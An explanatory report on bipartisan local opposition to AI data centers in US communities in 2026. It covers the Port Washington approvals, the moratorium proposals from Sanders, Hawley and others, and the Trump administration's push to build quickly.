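# Cross-partisan opposition to AI data centers in US communities in 2026

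## What a data center is and who decides where it goes

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computer servers that train or run AI models. In 2026, Democratic and Republican residents of American towns and counties fought plans for new ones, while President Donald Trump's administration pressed for faster building to win what it calls a race with China. Candidates from both parties ran advertisements against data centers before the November midterm elections, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). In *The Fight Against Data Centers Is Bringing Americans Together*, the columnist Sonali Kolhatkar (2026) argued that the issue was uniting a divided country and cited an August poll in which three quarters of respondents opposed data centers.

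### What is in the building

A data center looks like a very large warehouse with few windows. It holds racks of servers, the networking equipment that links them, and backup power. AI servers differ from older ones mainly in their chips. They rely on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do huge numbers of calculations in parallel and turn a great deal of electricity into heat.

The servers run day and night. Training a large model can occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks, and people send requests to finished models at every hour, so operators want uninterrupted power and install generators in case the grid fails. The servers also need constant cooling, which most sites provide with some mix of air and water. *The Physical Footprint of Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the planner Charlie Nichols (2025) for the American Planning Association, puts the water use of some of the largest AI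 sites at hundreds of thousands of gallons a day. The chillers, pumps and generators also produce a low-frequency noise that neighbors can hear.

Developers measure data centers by power demand, in megawatts. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. The average American home uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, so one megawatt of continuous power would supply roughly 830 homes. The largest data centers are called hyperscale. Nichols uses the word for sites built by big cloud or AI companies, often with more than a million square feet across a campus. Laws and ballot measures more often set a threshold for power demand, such as 25 megawatts. Older hyperscale sites had grid connections of 20 to 50 megawatts, while utilities now receive requests for 300 to 1,000 megawatts for a single campus.

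One campus beyond that range is under construction in Port Washington, Wisconsin, a city on Lake Michigan north of Milwaukee. Vantage Data Centers, a Denver company, is building it for OpenAI and Oracle at a cost of $15 billion. Duran (2025), in *Port Washington approves development agreement for $8 billion data center*, gave its power demand as 1.3 gigawatts. Running at full power all year, the campus would use 11.4 billion kilowatt-hours, as much electricity as about 1.08 million homes. The city of Milwaukee has 231,000 households. Full power all year is a generous assumption, and at 80 percent the campus would use as much as about 870,000 homes. The trade outlet Construction Owners gives a capacity of 902 megawatts, equivalent to about 750,000 homes at full power, but that figure may count only the servers and leave out the cooling.

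Some proposals are far larger. Stratos, which drew protesters to the Utah Capitol in May 2026, is planned for about 40,000 acres in Box Elder County and could use 9 gigawatts of power.

### Where the new ones are going

In February 2026, the United States had about 3,000 data centers in operation and more than 1,500 in development. Seets and Radde (2026) sorted both groups by location in the Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, using an industry database and the Census Bureau's definitions of urban and rural. They found that 67 percent of the planned sites are in rural areas, compared with 13 percent of the operating ones. If companies built all the planned sites, the number of rural data centers would rise from about 400 to more than 1,400. Nearly half of the planned sites are in the South, and about another quarter are in the Midwest.

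These are counts of sites, so a small server hall counts the same as a gigawatt campus. "Planned" also includes land that companies are only holding, some of which will probably never be built on.

Electricity explains much of the shift. Developers now care more about available power than closeness to users, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Rural Data Center Boom Comes Into Focus* (2026). Rural areas have open land and much of the country's generating equipment, as Brookings senior fellow Nicol Turner Lee pointed out in *Data centers in rural America* (2025). As a result, many officials must judge what would be their county's first data center. Pew found that 39 percent of planned sites are in counties that have none today, and Nichols notes that many zoning codes still do not contain the term "data center."

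### One proposal and its approvals

A data center needs approval from several agencies. The Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026) lists land-use authorities, fire officials, air and water regulators and a utility commission, many of them working at the same time. Wisconsin divides responsibility in a similar way, and Port Washington's data center campus went through nearly all of its reviews in 2025.

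Cloverleaf Infrastructure, a Houston company, assembles sites and permits, then sells them to a company that will build. Data Center Dynamics reported that Cloverleaf had options on many of the properties by January 2025. An option gives a buyer the right, but not the obligation, to purchase at an agreed price before a deadline, so a developer can reserve farmland while the approvals are still uncertain. Aaron Bilyeu, a Cloverleaf executive, told the local reporter Ziehm in *Data center complex to seek city tax break* that about 2,000 acres were under contract and that the company would buy only after annexation and zoning. In the last week of June 2025, weeks after the rezoning, a Vantage affiliate bought 618 acres for $18.6 million, about $30,000 an acre, according to The Daily Reporter (2025).

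At this stage the landowner decides, and the only way to intervene is to refuse to sell. Neighbors often don't know about the talks because most such deals involve nondisclosure agreements, according to Turner Lee. Refusing to sell also protects only the owner's land. Fortune (2026) reported that a Kentucky farm owner named Huddleston turned down $26 million, but the data center, if built, would go up next door.

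The city council decided next. The Port Washington site lay outside the city limits, so the city had to annex it and then rezone it. Rezoning changes how land may legally be used, in this case from mostly farming to a "Technology Campus District." An appointed plan commission makes a recommendation, and the elected Common Council votes. According to the City of Port Washington's *Fact sheet* (2025), the council created the new type of district on April 15, 2025, and annexed and rezoned the first land on May 20. Both votes were unanimous and followed public hearings. Residents can speak at such hearings, and did from the start. In January, a man who lived inside the site told the council that his family would throw a "very large party" if the plan collapsed, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Port Washington council OKs annexation deal for data center*.

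Many places would not have held a hearing. If a zoning code allows data centers in a district, or planners classify them as warehouses, a developer can build "by right," which means staff approve the drawings if they meet the code. Nichols warns that residents may then not learn of a project until the bulldozers arrive.

Then the company negotiated its taxes. A tax abatement is a tax reduction or exemption that a government grants to attract a project. Wisconsin exempts data centers from sales and use tax, which Bilyeu called the incentive the industry wants most. The city created a tax incremental district, or TID. Vantage pays about $175 million up front for infrastructure, and the city repays it with the extra property tax collected as the campus raises the land's value. Once Vantage is repaid, the district closes and the extra tax goes to the city, schools and county. The Common Council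 approved the district on November 4, 2025, and a Joint Review Board confirmed it two weeks later.

Residents could speak at the plan commission's hearing on the district and could sue afterwards. A local group, Great Lakes Neighbors United, sued, and said the reimbursement and interest would eventually total more than $458 million over 18 years. The city answered that Vantage was the only taxpayer putting money in. A county judge, Adam Gerol, dismissed the case in September 2026, according to *Judge Dismisses Challenge To Port Washington Data Center Subsidy* (Schulz, 2026).

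The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin, a state agency, approves the terms on which the utility, We Energies, must supply the campus with electricity. In April 2026, after a review of about a year, the commission changed and approved a large-load tariff, special terms for very big customers meant to keep their costs off everyone else's bills. Members of the public could comment, and organized groups could join the case as parties. None of them could use it to stop the campus, because the commission does not regulate the permitting, construction or operation of data centers, as Wisconsin Utility Investors' *PSC Overhauls We Energies' Data Center Tariff* (2026) points out. The commission also reviews the transmission line to the site, so even the city could only ask for an alternate route, which it did by proclamation in October 2025.

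The last set of permits came from the state's Department of Natural Resources (DNR). Wisconsin DNR's *Port Washington Data Center Proposal* covers wetlands, stormwater and air pollution. The air review was needed because of 45 diesel emergency generators with a combined output of 87 megawatts. The department held a public hearing on the air permit in April 2026. By then Vantage had been preparing the site for four months under wetland and stormwater approvals it already had. The reviews overlap, and a resident who waits for the final hearing may be commenting on a project already well under way.

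Opponents again fell back on the courts. Environmental groups sued the DNR in July 2026 because the state had skipped a full environmental impact statement, the most detailed form of review (Redman, 2026, *Environmental Groups Sue DNR Over Port Washington Data Center Review*). They settled in October. The Sierra Club (2026) announced that the settlement requires the DNR to study the environmental effects of data centers statewide.

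### Initiatives, referendums, recalls and moratoriums

Residents who lose at a hearing have other options, which depend on state law. In an initiative, voters draft a law, collect signatures and force a vote on it. A referendum is a popular vote on a particular law or decision. A petition, a council or an existing law can trigger one.

Port Washington residents gathered more than 1,000 signatures for an ordinance requiring voters to approve, by referendum, any new tax district worth more than $10 million. It passed in April 2026 with 66 percent of the vote. Business groups had sued to keep it off the ballot, arguing that it would drive investment away, but Judge Gerol dismissed their suit in October (Schulz, 2026, *Judge Dismisses Suit Opposing Port Washington Residents New Power*). The ordinance came too late for opponents of the campus, because the city had said in December 2025 that it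 would apply only to future projects.

A recall is a petition that forces an election on whether to remove an official before their term ends. Great Lakes Neighbors United tried to recall Mayor Ted Neitzke. The group needed 1,600 signatures by mid-February 2026 and reported having about 800 in January, according to TMJ4, a Milwaukee television station. Neitzke was still mayor in April. Voters can also remove officials in ordinary elections. In Festus, Missouri, the council approved a plan for a $6 billion data center on March 30, 2026. Eight days later, voters voted out every incumbent on the ballot, who made up half of the council, according to KCUR's *Voters in a Missouri town ousted every incumbent council member* (2026).

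A moratorium is a time-limited halt on permits or construction, usually to give officials time to write rules. Minneapolis, Spokane and Sarasota County in Florida have adopted one. A ban has no end date. Voters in Monterey Park, California, were the first in the country to pass one.

### Why the power to refuse is mostly local

Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, told NPR that local governments "are really the only ones who can turn down a data center project" (Mathur and Sharma, 2026, *Data centers are expensive, unpopular*). This is because each body makes a different kind of decision. An air or water regulator generally checks whether an application meets a standard, and a developer who meets it can expect the permit. The utility commission sets price and terms. A rezoning is a political choice, and a council may vote no because it would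 rather keep the farmland.

Local governments' power to refuse a data center is limited. They lose it where the zoning code allows data centers by right, and a state can take it away, which is called preemption. West Virginia has moved approval of data centers to the state level. In Utah, a state body called the Military Installation Development Authority controls land use within its own project areas. A project may also go ahead after a local refusal. Fortune reported that residents of Saline Township, Michigan, voted down an OpenAI-Oracle data center and that construction started weeks later.

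### Main events, July 2025 to November 2026

- **July 2025:** Trump signs an executive order to speed up federal permits for data centers.
- **November 4, 2025:** Port Washington's council creates the tax district for the Vantage campus.
- **March 2026:** Trump announces the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which calls on AI companies to build, bring or buy the power they need.
- **April 7, 2026:** Festus voters remove their incumbents, and Port Washington voters pass their ordinance.
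- **April 24, 2026:** Governor Janet Mills of Maine vetoes what would have been the first statewide moratorium. Wisconsin regulators rule on We Energies' tariff the same day.
- **July 2026:** Governor Kathy Hochul of New York orders a one-year pause on new hyperscale data centers.
- **September 2, 2026:** OtherWords publishes Kolhatkar's column.
- **October 2026:** The Wisconsin DNR agrees to a statewide environmental review, and Port Washington's ordinance survives in court.
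- **November 3, 2026:** Americans vote in the midterm elections, and some communities also decide local measures on data centers.

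## Why progressive and conservative opponents object

People who oppose the same data center at the same hearing often want different things. Progressive groups mostly ask for a national halt, and many object to how companies are developing AI as well as to the buildings. Conservative opponents mostly want their own town or county to be able to refuse data centers, and talk more about farmland, tax breaks and secret deals. Their objections overlap a good deal, especially on electricity bills, and several politicians changed position during the year.

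### Kolhatkar's case for a moratorium

Kolhatkar began her September column with basic needs. Data centers use land, water and power, pollute the air, and give off heat in an already warming climate, so anyone who cares about these things has a reason to worry, whatever their party. These harms vary a lot in size from site to site, and she did not try to measure them.

She also described data centers as symbols of how AI companies are gambling with the country's economic stability. She cited economists who fear an "AI bubble," meaning that investors have put far more money into AI than it will earn back, and warned that if the bubble burst, it could take down the entire system. Unlike the objection about basic needs, this one applies wherever a data center is built, even in an empty desert where it would threaten nobody's well.

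Her third point was corporate influence. Thomas Meyer, deputy political director of the environmental group Food & Water Watch, told her that companies are "basically offering open bribes to governments at all levels" to win approval. Neither of them identified a payment that would legally count as a bribe, and Meyer may have meant the money that companies promise to host communities.

Trump calls AI a race that the country must win. Kolhatkar answered that the real race is among tech companies, to build in as many places as possible before residents can stop them. If she is right, fighting one town at a time is too slow, because a company that loses in one county can go ahead in the next. The demand for a national moratorium follows from this argument, but she conceded that gridlock in Congress and Trump's support for the industry rule one out for now. In the meantime, she pointed to state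 and local pauses and to one success in Washington, where environmental organizations defeated the Protect American AI Act in the spring of 2026. She said the act would have opened environmental loopholes for data centers.

### The letters to Congress and the coalition

The letter behind Kolhatkar's demand, dated December 8, 2025, asked Congress for a moratorium on all new data centers until adequate regulations were in place. Food & Water Watch organized the letter and more than 230 organizations signed it, according to the group's *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025).

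Six months later the group sent a second letter with more than 520 signers, including Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and Good Jobs First, which tracks corporate subsidies. The signers now asked only for a halt to new hyperscale data centers. As quoted in Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026), they argued that generative AI and cryptocurrency raise demand for power, which increases fossil fuel pollution, strain on water and electricity prices. They also cited lost jobs, social instability and economic concentration, which are effects of AI and would occur wherever the data centers were built.

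The Stop Data Centers Coalition started the same day, June 11, 2026. It shares information with local campaigns, connects them with members of national groups that raise money, and pushes for data center pauses at every level of government. In Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech's AI Data Centers* (2026), the organizers called it broad and diverse, with health, faith, labor and community groups alongside environmental ones. That description is partly fair, but none of the eight groups they named on the coordinating committee is conservative. One is Our Revolution, which grew out of Bernie Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign.

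Members also differ on what a halt is for. Two organizers at Third Act, a climate group for older Americans, said that a moratorium would give the country time "to get it right." Emily Wurth, organizing director of Food & Water Watch, said the question was "not how, but if" the industry can operate responsibly. New rules might therefore satisfy Third Act but not Wurth. The coalition's slogan, "No New Data Centers!", gives no end date for a halt.

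### The federal moratorium bill

Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, endorsed a national moratorium in December 2025 and was probably the first member of Congress to do so, as Davidson reported in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (2025). He introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in the Senate on March 25, 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the House version on June 24 with nine Democratic cosponsors.

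Most of the bill is about AI. Fifteen of its sixteen findings are predictions and warnings about AI or calls to slow it down, many from technology executives. The other is about a data center, Meta's site in Louisiana. Ocasio-Cortez's own reasons were similarly broad. In her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), she listed surveillance by immigration agents and sexually explicit deepfakes before electric bills.

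The text of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts with very dense server racks or liquid cooling. Nobody could start, continue or upgrade such a site until Congress had passed laws to:

- make the federal government review AI products before their release
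- prevent job losses from AI and share the industry's wealth with the public
- ensure that later data centers do not raise bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment
- let affected communities approve or reject each data center
- end government subsidies for data centers and require union jobs

As written, the ban covers construction already under way, so it would stop a half-built campus such as the one in Port Washington. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws, presumably to keep the work from moving abroad.

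LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists no action on either version beyond referrals to committees in March and June. On November 17, two weeks after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, several House Democrats and two newly elected ones called for the moratorium's passage at a Food & Water Watch event, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). They included Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee. The bills expire with this Congress in early January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them, and Trump could veto any that passed.

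Some Democrats support a narrower halt. After visiting the site of a proposed OpenAI data center in August, Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia called for a statewide moratorium, exempting projects that do not raise bills, pollute, or involve nondisclosure agreements or sweetheart deals, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

### The environmental justice argument

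*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) traces much of the current opposition to Memphis, Tennessee. Black-led groups there, such as Memphis Community Against Pollution and Young, Gifted & Green, challenged Elon Musk's company xAI over pollution from its data center and the lack of public oversight. They saw the project as part of an old pattern in which industry puts its dirtiest facilities near Black neighborhoods while the benefits go elsewhere.

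According to Mahoney, Black environmental activists have for generations wanted a say in whether polluting facilities come to their neighborhoods at all, so cleaner equipment would meet only part of their demand. The NAACP took up the issue in January 2026 at a two-day conference in Washington called "Stop Dirty Data." Indigenous groups have similarly demanded a three-year data center moratorium on tribal lands, according to AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*.

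Mahoney reported that data centers are more likely to be in communities of color. This may be truer of existing sites than of planned ones. Most planned sites are rural, and rural America is whiter than the country as a whole, though many rural counties in the South have large Black populations. Some organizers have broadened the argument to include rural communities. Myaisha Hayes of MediaJustice, a member of the coalition, said developers target rural communities, low-income communities and communities of color.

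These groups have a particular reason to distrust purely local solutions. According to Convergence's *Is Data Center Resistance a New Vehicle for Multiracial Democracy?*, a largely white community in Georgia defeated a data center in 2025, and the plan then moved to a Black community in South Carolina. Convergence, a magazine for left-wing organizers, named neither place, so the story is hard to check. It is plausible, though, because if every community can refuse, developers will look for the ones least able to organize, hire lawyers or turn down the tax revenue.

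### The conservative case

In Sand Springs, a city next to Tulsa, Oklahoma, many residents fighting a data center voted for Trump three times. City leaders had annexed 827 acres of farmland miles outside town and begun secret talks with a technology company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center rebellion is here, and it's reshaping the political landscape*. Hundreds of people came to meetings. Brian Ingram, a Trump voter who lives beside the site, said that Trump and Oklahoma's Republican governor, Kevin Stitt, both want data centers but will not have to live with them. "You know, this affects us," he said. This is the conservative argument for local control, which holds that the people who bear the consequences of a decision should make it, even when their own party's politicians disagree with them.

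Jesse Ramos, who directs the Montana branch of the free-market group Americans for Prosperity, made a more historical version of this argument in the Washington Examiner article *Rural America was told 'learn to code'* (2026). Ramos argued that for decades, regulators and urban elites shut down mines, mills and logging because they were dirty and told the workers to find something else, and that many of the same people now want rural towns to welcome server farms on the old sites. Despite his resentment of distant planners, Ramos supports building data centers and thinks rural residents would too if Washington also let them mine, drill and cut timber.

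#### Farmland and property

Ingram's lawn sign read "Jesus Was Born on Ag Land." Rick Plummer, who raises roping horses next to the Sand Springs site, compared the developer's promises to chocolate icing on a dog turd. Both objected that an industrial campus would end the way of life people had moved or stayed there for. Some farmers are also concerned about food. Ida Huddleston, the Kentucky farm owner who turned down $26 million, said that food and land were disappearing (Etelson, 2026, *The Small-Town Revolt Against Big Tech*). A vegetable grower in Hillsboro, Oregon, told Etelson that speculators had pushed land prices beyond his reach.

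Property rights are an awkward basis for conservative opposition to data centers. Huddleston exercised hers when she refused to sell, but a neighbor who wants to sell to a developer has the same rights, and a county that denies the rezoning blocks that sale. Conservatives who oppose a rezoning are in effect putting the surrounding owners' use of their land ahead of the seller's.

#### Subsidies

Thirty-six states offer data centers tax exemptions, and those in Virginia cost $1.9 billion in 2025, as Etelson reported. To many conservatives, this looks like the government favoring one industry and making everyone else pay for it. Republican officials often raise concerns about tax incentives and strain on the grid, while Democrats tend to focus on the environment, according to a report by the tracking project Data Center Watch that Teirstein and Yoder quote in *America's data center backlash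 is bipartisan*.

Residents' objections can cross party lines. Box Elder County, Utah, gave Trump nearly 80 percent of its vote in 2024. Opponents of the Stratos project there object to its property tax breaks and power demand, and they also fear for the Great Salt Lake, which is drying up. They can worry about a lake they can see without agreeing with Greenpeace about emissions.

#### Distrust of technology companies

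Secrecy drove much of the opposition in Oklahoma. In Coweta, across Tulsa from Sand Springs, residents petitioned for the firing of a city official who had signed a nondisclosure agreement. Sand Springs city manager Mike Carter defended such agreements as routine and said the city had signed one with Olive Garden, but the data center developer was asking for 827 acres, far more than a restaurant needs. In La Pine, Oregon, a man in a red Trump hat told the council that data center companies choose small towns because the people are easier to manipulate. The council voted unanimously in May 2026 to drop the sale of public land to the developer.

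### DeSantis, Hawley and other Republicans

Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, has been the most consistent Republican advocate of a local veto. In May 2026 he signed SB 484, which preserves local governments' authority to reject large data centers but does not stop counties from approving them. The law also requires utilities to file large-load tariffs and adds protections for water. It passed 31–6 in the Senate and 92–16 in the House, according to The Capitolist's *DeSantis signs legislation imposing regulations on data centers, large power users* (2026). DeSantis also wanted more openness, but the House refused, and companies can still keep their plans confidential for a year, Creative Loafing Tampa Bay reported.

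In February 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GRID Act, which would require data centers to bring their own power sources. At an event in March, Hawley warned that residents would start refusing every data center unless Congress guaranteed protection for their bills and water, according to St. Joseph Post's *Missouri U.S. Senator on data center moratorium* (2026). On November 11, after heavy Republican losses, he became the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium. A spokesperson said the moratorium should last until Congress passes a "bill of rights" that guarantees no rate increases, according to Merino (2026), in *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium*. Sanders's bill sets a long list of conditions rather than this single one.

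Hawley's colleagues hold a range of views. Roger Marshall of Kansas said in July that he would "certainly support" local moratoriums. Katie Britt of Alabama said in September that the country needs neither a national moratorium nor "a data center on every corner," according to Semafor's *Britt*. *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* (Hawking, 2026) reports that Governor Greg Abbott announced a freeze on approvals in September, lost his reelection race to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa in November, and lifted the freeze that month. Hinojosa had called the freeze a scam that he would probably end right after the election. Abbott's reversal is a reason for some caution about positions that politicians took in the fall of 2026.

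### How conservatives answered Trump's post

On August 31 Trump wrote that communities resisting data centers would "end up being backwards and poor," and ended with a call to "let Data Reign." Some of his supporters objected within hours. Shannon Joy, a conservative radio host, called the post "full Techno-Fascist" and accused him of embracing land grabs. Liz Dickinson, a Republican-leaning political operative and former CIA analyst, wrote that people who live among data centers have many reasons to oppose them. She also answered Trump's warnings about China by pointing out that he had let Chinese buyers acquire American farmland. A user with "Ultra MAGA" in the account name wrote on Truth Social, Trump's platform, "I have to disagree with this one."

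These replies come from Raw Story's *Conservatives repulsed as Trump warns disobedient towns will become 'backwards and poor'* (2026). Raw Story, a left-leaning site, picked out a few posts and described the reaction on Truth Social as mixed. The posts are good evidence of what conservative critics minded (the land and the contempt), but not of how many critics there were.

In September, after Trump had posted that he was the only "guardrail" AI needed, DeSantis said more officially that he still wanted controls (Turner, 2026, *Trump says he's the only 'guardrail' needed for AI data centers*).

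### Where the demands differ

| Who | What they want | What would satisfy them |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | A national halt to building and upgrading AI data centers | Federal laws on AI safety, jobs, wealth, climate, bills, local consent, subsidies and union labor |
| Stop Data Centers Coalition | A national halt, plus state and local pauses | Strong regulations for some members, perhaps nothing for others |
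| Hawley | A federal moratorium | A guarantee of no rate increases |
| Warnock | A moratorium in Georgia | Projects with no added bills, pollution or secret deals |
| DeSantis | Local power to refuse, with state rules on cost and water | Mostly law since May 2026 |
| Residents fighting the Sand Springs and Coweta projects | Refusal of one project | Its withdrawal |

Most of these opponents complain about electricity bills, and Congress could address that complaint without halting construction, so they are most likely to split over this issue. In September 2026, a Senate Democrat blocked a Republican-led bill to make technology companies pay for the power and infrastructure they need because the bill did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*. Trump had said he would sign it. A stronger version would give Hawley what he asked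 for but meet only one of Sanders's demands. Matt Hasan, an economist interviewed by Newsweek, similarly distinguished a coalition that demands accountability from one that is prepared to stop construction nationally.

Opponents could also disagree about how to keep bills down. Hawley's GRID Act would have data centers supply their own power. If that power comes from on-site gas turbines, household bills may be protected, but neighbors would breathe the exhaust and emissions would rise. A Missouri homeowner might accept that, but the coalition's members would not, because fossil fuel pollution is among their main reasons for seeking a halt.

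Sanders's bill would combine national and local control, at least on paper, by giving communities a veto once the moratorium ends. But until then, a town that wants a data center couldn't get one. When Sanders first proposed a halt, White House AI czar David Sacks objected that it would block new data centers "even if states want them." Conservatives who believe in local control have to take that objection seriously, because a federal ban takes the decision away from communities whether or not they want a data center.

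Opponents who block a single site can shift the data center and its harms to another community. Allen Prather, who led the Coweta petition, wanted the data center to "go someplace else." Environmental justice groups object to that outcome because other residents would bear the burden. Relocation also doesn't satisfy people who object to AI itself, since the same models would run in another county. Hawley is a partial exception on the right because his concerns extend to AI itself. He has investigated OpenAI and pressed witnesses about who is liable when AI agents go rogue.

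Party loyalty could break the alliance even if none of these disagreements does. Alex Beauchamp of Food & Water Watch worked on the campaign that led New York to ban fracking, a method of drilling for gas, in 2014. He told Teirstein and Yoder that many Republicans were angry about fracking at first, but it slowly became a partisan issue as the industry and Republican officials portrayed opposition as a green plot against working people. Only five states now ban it. Data center opponents already face a similar charge, that the Chinese Communist Party is behind them, which Food & Water Watch calls laughable. So far, though, the pressure on Republican politicians has mostly favored the alliance. Hawley moved toward the Democrats' position a week after his party lost.

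## The argument for building quickly

The Trump administration wants more data centers built sooner, with fewer federal rules. Its main argument is competition with China. Companies, unions and some local officials also want fast construction, but mostly for profits, wages and tax revenue, which are reasons that don't depend on China.

### The race with China

The White House argued in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, that AI will determine which countries are powerful, computing capacity will determine who leads in AI, and China is competing hard, so delay is dangerous.

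According to the plan's introduction, whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits." The administration compared this to winning the space race, in a passage that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reprinted in *Noteworthy* (2025). The comparison matters because a race to the moon has a finish line and one winner. If AI turns out to be more like electricity or steel, which many countries produced and profited from, arriving some months late would do much less harm.

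Computing capacity matters because training and running AI models takes enormous numbers of chips, and the chips need buildings and power. The administration wants more of both in the United States. It also wants stricter enforcement of the export controls that keep AI computing hardware from rivals, which makes sense only if computing capacity largely determines who wins the AI race.

The worry about China is mostly about electricity. American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s, according to the plan, while China has rapidly built out its grid. But the plan also describes the United States as the current leader in data center construction, computing hardware and models. Trump went further in an August 2026 interview and said the country was ahead of China "by a lot," according to Axios' *Trump says communities that oppose data centers are "making a mistake"* (2026). The United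 States could be ahead now and still have reason to worry if a power shortage would gradually erode its lead, but a year's delay should be less worrying the larger that lead is.

The administration blamed permitting for much of the delay. It wrote in its plan that existing environmental rules make it "almost impossible" to build at the necessary speed (quoted by the law firm Davis Polk, 2025). Another law firm, Mitchell Williams, cited the line "Build, Baby, Build!" as typical of the plan's tone.

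Politicians have since used the same reasoning to oppose a moratorium. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum compared a pause to waving a "surrender flag" to China. John Fetterman, a Democratic senator from Pennsylvania, agreed and called the idea "China First," according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers* (2026). Chris Backemeyer, a Democratic congressional candidate in Nebraska and former State Department employee, told Weissert and Montoya Bryan (2026), in *Polarized America united around one issue*, that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have offered to host data centers for the United States and that the technology might end up concentrated abroad. His concern applies even if China gains nothing, because American companies would still need somewhere to put their servers.

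All of this concerns the national total. One town's refusal weakens the country only if the developer can't find another site in time.

### Federal measures to speed construction

Trump signed an executive order on permits the same week the plan came out. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with the power lines, gas turbines and chip factories that supply them. A project can also qualify in other ways, such as when its sponsor commits at least $500 million. The Port Washington campus, at $15 billion and 1.3 gigawatts, would far exceed both thresholds.

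The order directed the Commerce Department to start offering financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. It directed the Environmental Protection Agency to rewrite air and water rules that slow these projects, and the Interior, Energy and Defense departments to find federal land for them. It also narrowed the use of the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions. Agencies were to write new exemptions and to presume that federal money covering less than half of a project's cost does not by itself trigger a review. Under that presumption, a $15 billion campus could receive $7 billion in federal loans without an environmental study of the loans.

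The order is still in force. Levy (2026) reported in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* that by August 2026 the administration was also helping companies connect data centers to power plants and trying to turn Cold War uranium enrichment plants into combined data center and power sites. None of these measures can rezone farmland. Port Washington's approvals came mostly from the city and the state, and the order could have affected little in those approvals beyond the pollution rules that state regulators apply.

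Congress has done less. The SPEED Act, a bipartisan bill to accelerate construction of AI infrastructure and other projects, passed the House in December 2025 but had not passed the Senate by August 2026. U.S. Congress' *Protect American AI Act of 2026* (2026), whose defeat Kolhatkar celebrated, was narrower and more aggressive. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced it on March 24, 2026. Opponents could still have sued over a data center's federal environmental review, but winning would not have stopped the project, because a judge who found the review illegal would have had to leave the permit in place and send the matter back to the agency to fix. Opponents would also have had only 90 days to challenge a final permit. The bill covered data centers of every kind and size, as well as anything built mainly to support one, such as a gas plant.

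The House Judiciary Committee scheduled the bill for a vote two days after its introduction, then pulled it. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican on the committee, had announced that he would vote no because "no industry deserves special treatment under the law." He added, "If the regulations are too onerous, repeal them for everyone." According to *Republicans split on how to legislate on data centers* (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026), Massie said other Republicans were also uncomfortable, while Baumgartner attributed the withdrawal to logistics. In *How We Rallied a Big Coalition to Stop a Shady Data Center Bill*, the environmental law group Earthjustice credited the coalition it had assembled with stopping the bill. Massie's account looks more likely than Baumgartner's, because a scheduling problem should have been easy to fix, but the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Some Congressional Lawmakers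 Have Attempted To Push Back Against AI Data Centers* still described the bill as pulled in June. Pressure from environmental groups may also have helped.

In September 2026, the House voted 417–3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make AI data centers pay for grid upgrades (Hale, 2026, *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*).

### Trump's appeal to towns

Trump can't order a council to approve a rezoning, so he tried persuasion. After Governor Hochul paused new hyperscale sites in July, he wrote that the taxes and jobs from data centers were "LIQUID GOLD" and that New York's share would go to Alabama, Florida, Texas and other states (reprinted in Griffing, 2026, *Trump Pushes Hard For Data Centers*). In mid-August he told cryptocurrency executives at the White House that if he were a mayor or governor with a chance at a data center, he "would absolutely want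 it because the jobs are enormous" (Bedayn, Levy and Bauer, 2026, *Trump oblivious to voter fury about data centers*).

In a harsher post on August 31, Trump wrote that the only reason for communities to refuse data centers was that they wanted to end up "backwards and poor." He said towns that wanted to be "successful and rich," with lower taxes and plenty of jobs, should let them in. He called the industry the "Golden Goose" and told readers they would have only themselves to blame if they killed it. He added that China "could not be happier with this anti Data Center movement." Fetterman made similar arguments the same day, according to The Inquirer (2026).

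Trump's claim in the post that local refusals help China is hard to reconcile with his assurance that there were "plenty of other places that want them." If there are, a town that refuses a data center loses the money, but the country still gets the data center and China gains nothing. China benefits only if few places are willing, and in that case a town has much more bargaining power than the post implies.

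By October Trump was taking a gentler approach, writing that companies should "make deals" with communities and pay residents a "dividend," according to TechSpot's *Trump tells data center companies to make financial deals with local communities* (2026).

### Companies, unions and local officials

Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft expected to spend more than $700 billion on American data centers in 2026, as Levy reported, so they lose a great deal when projects stall. They have also put money into politics. Build American AI, an advocacy group tied to the pro-AI super PAC Leading the Future, had $50 million ready to defend data centers, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *Let data reign* (2026).

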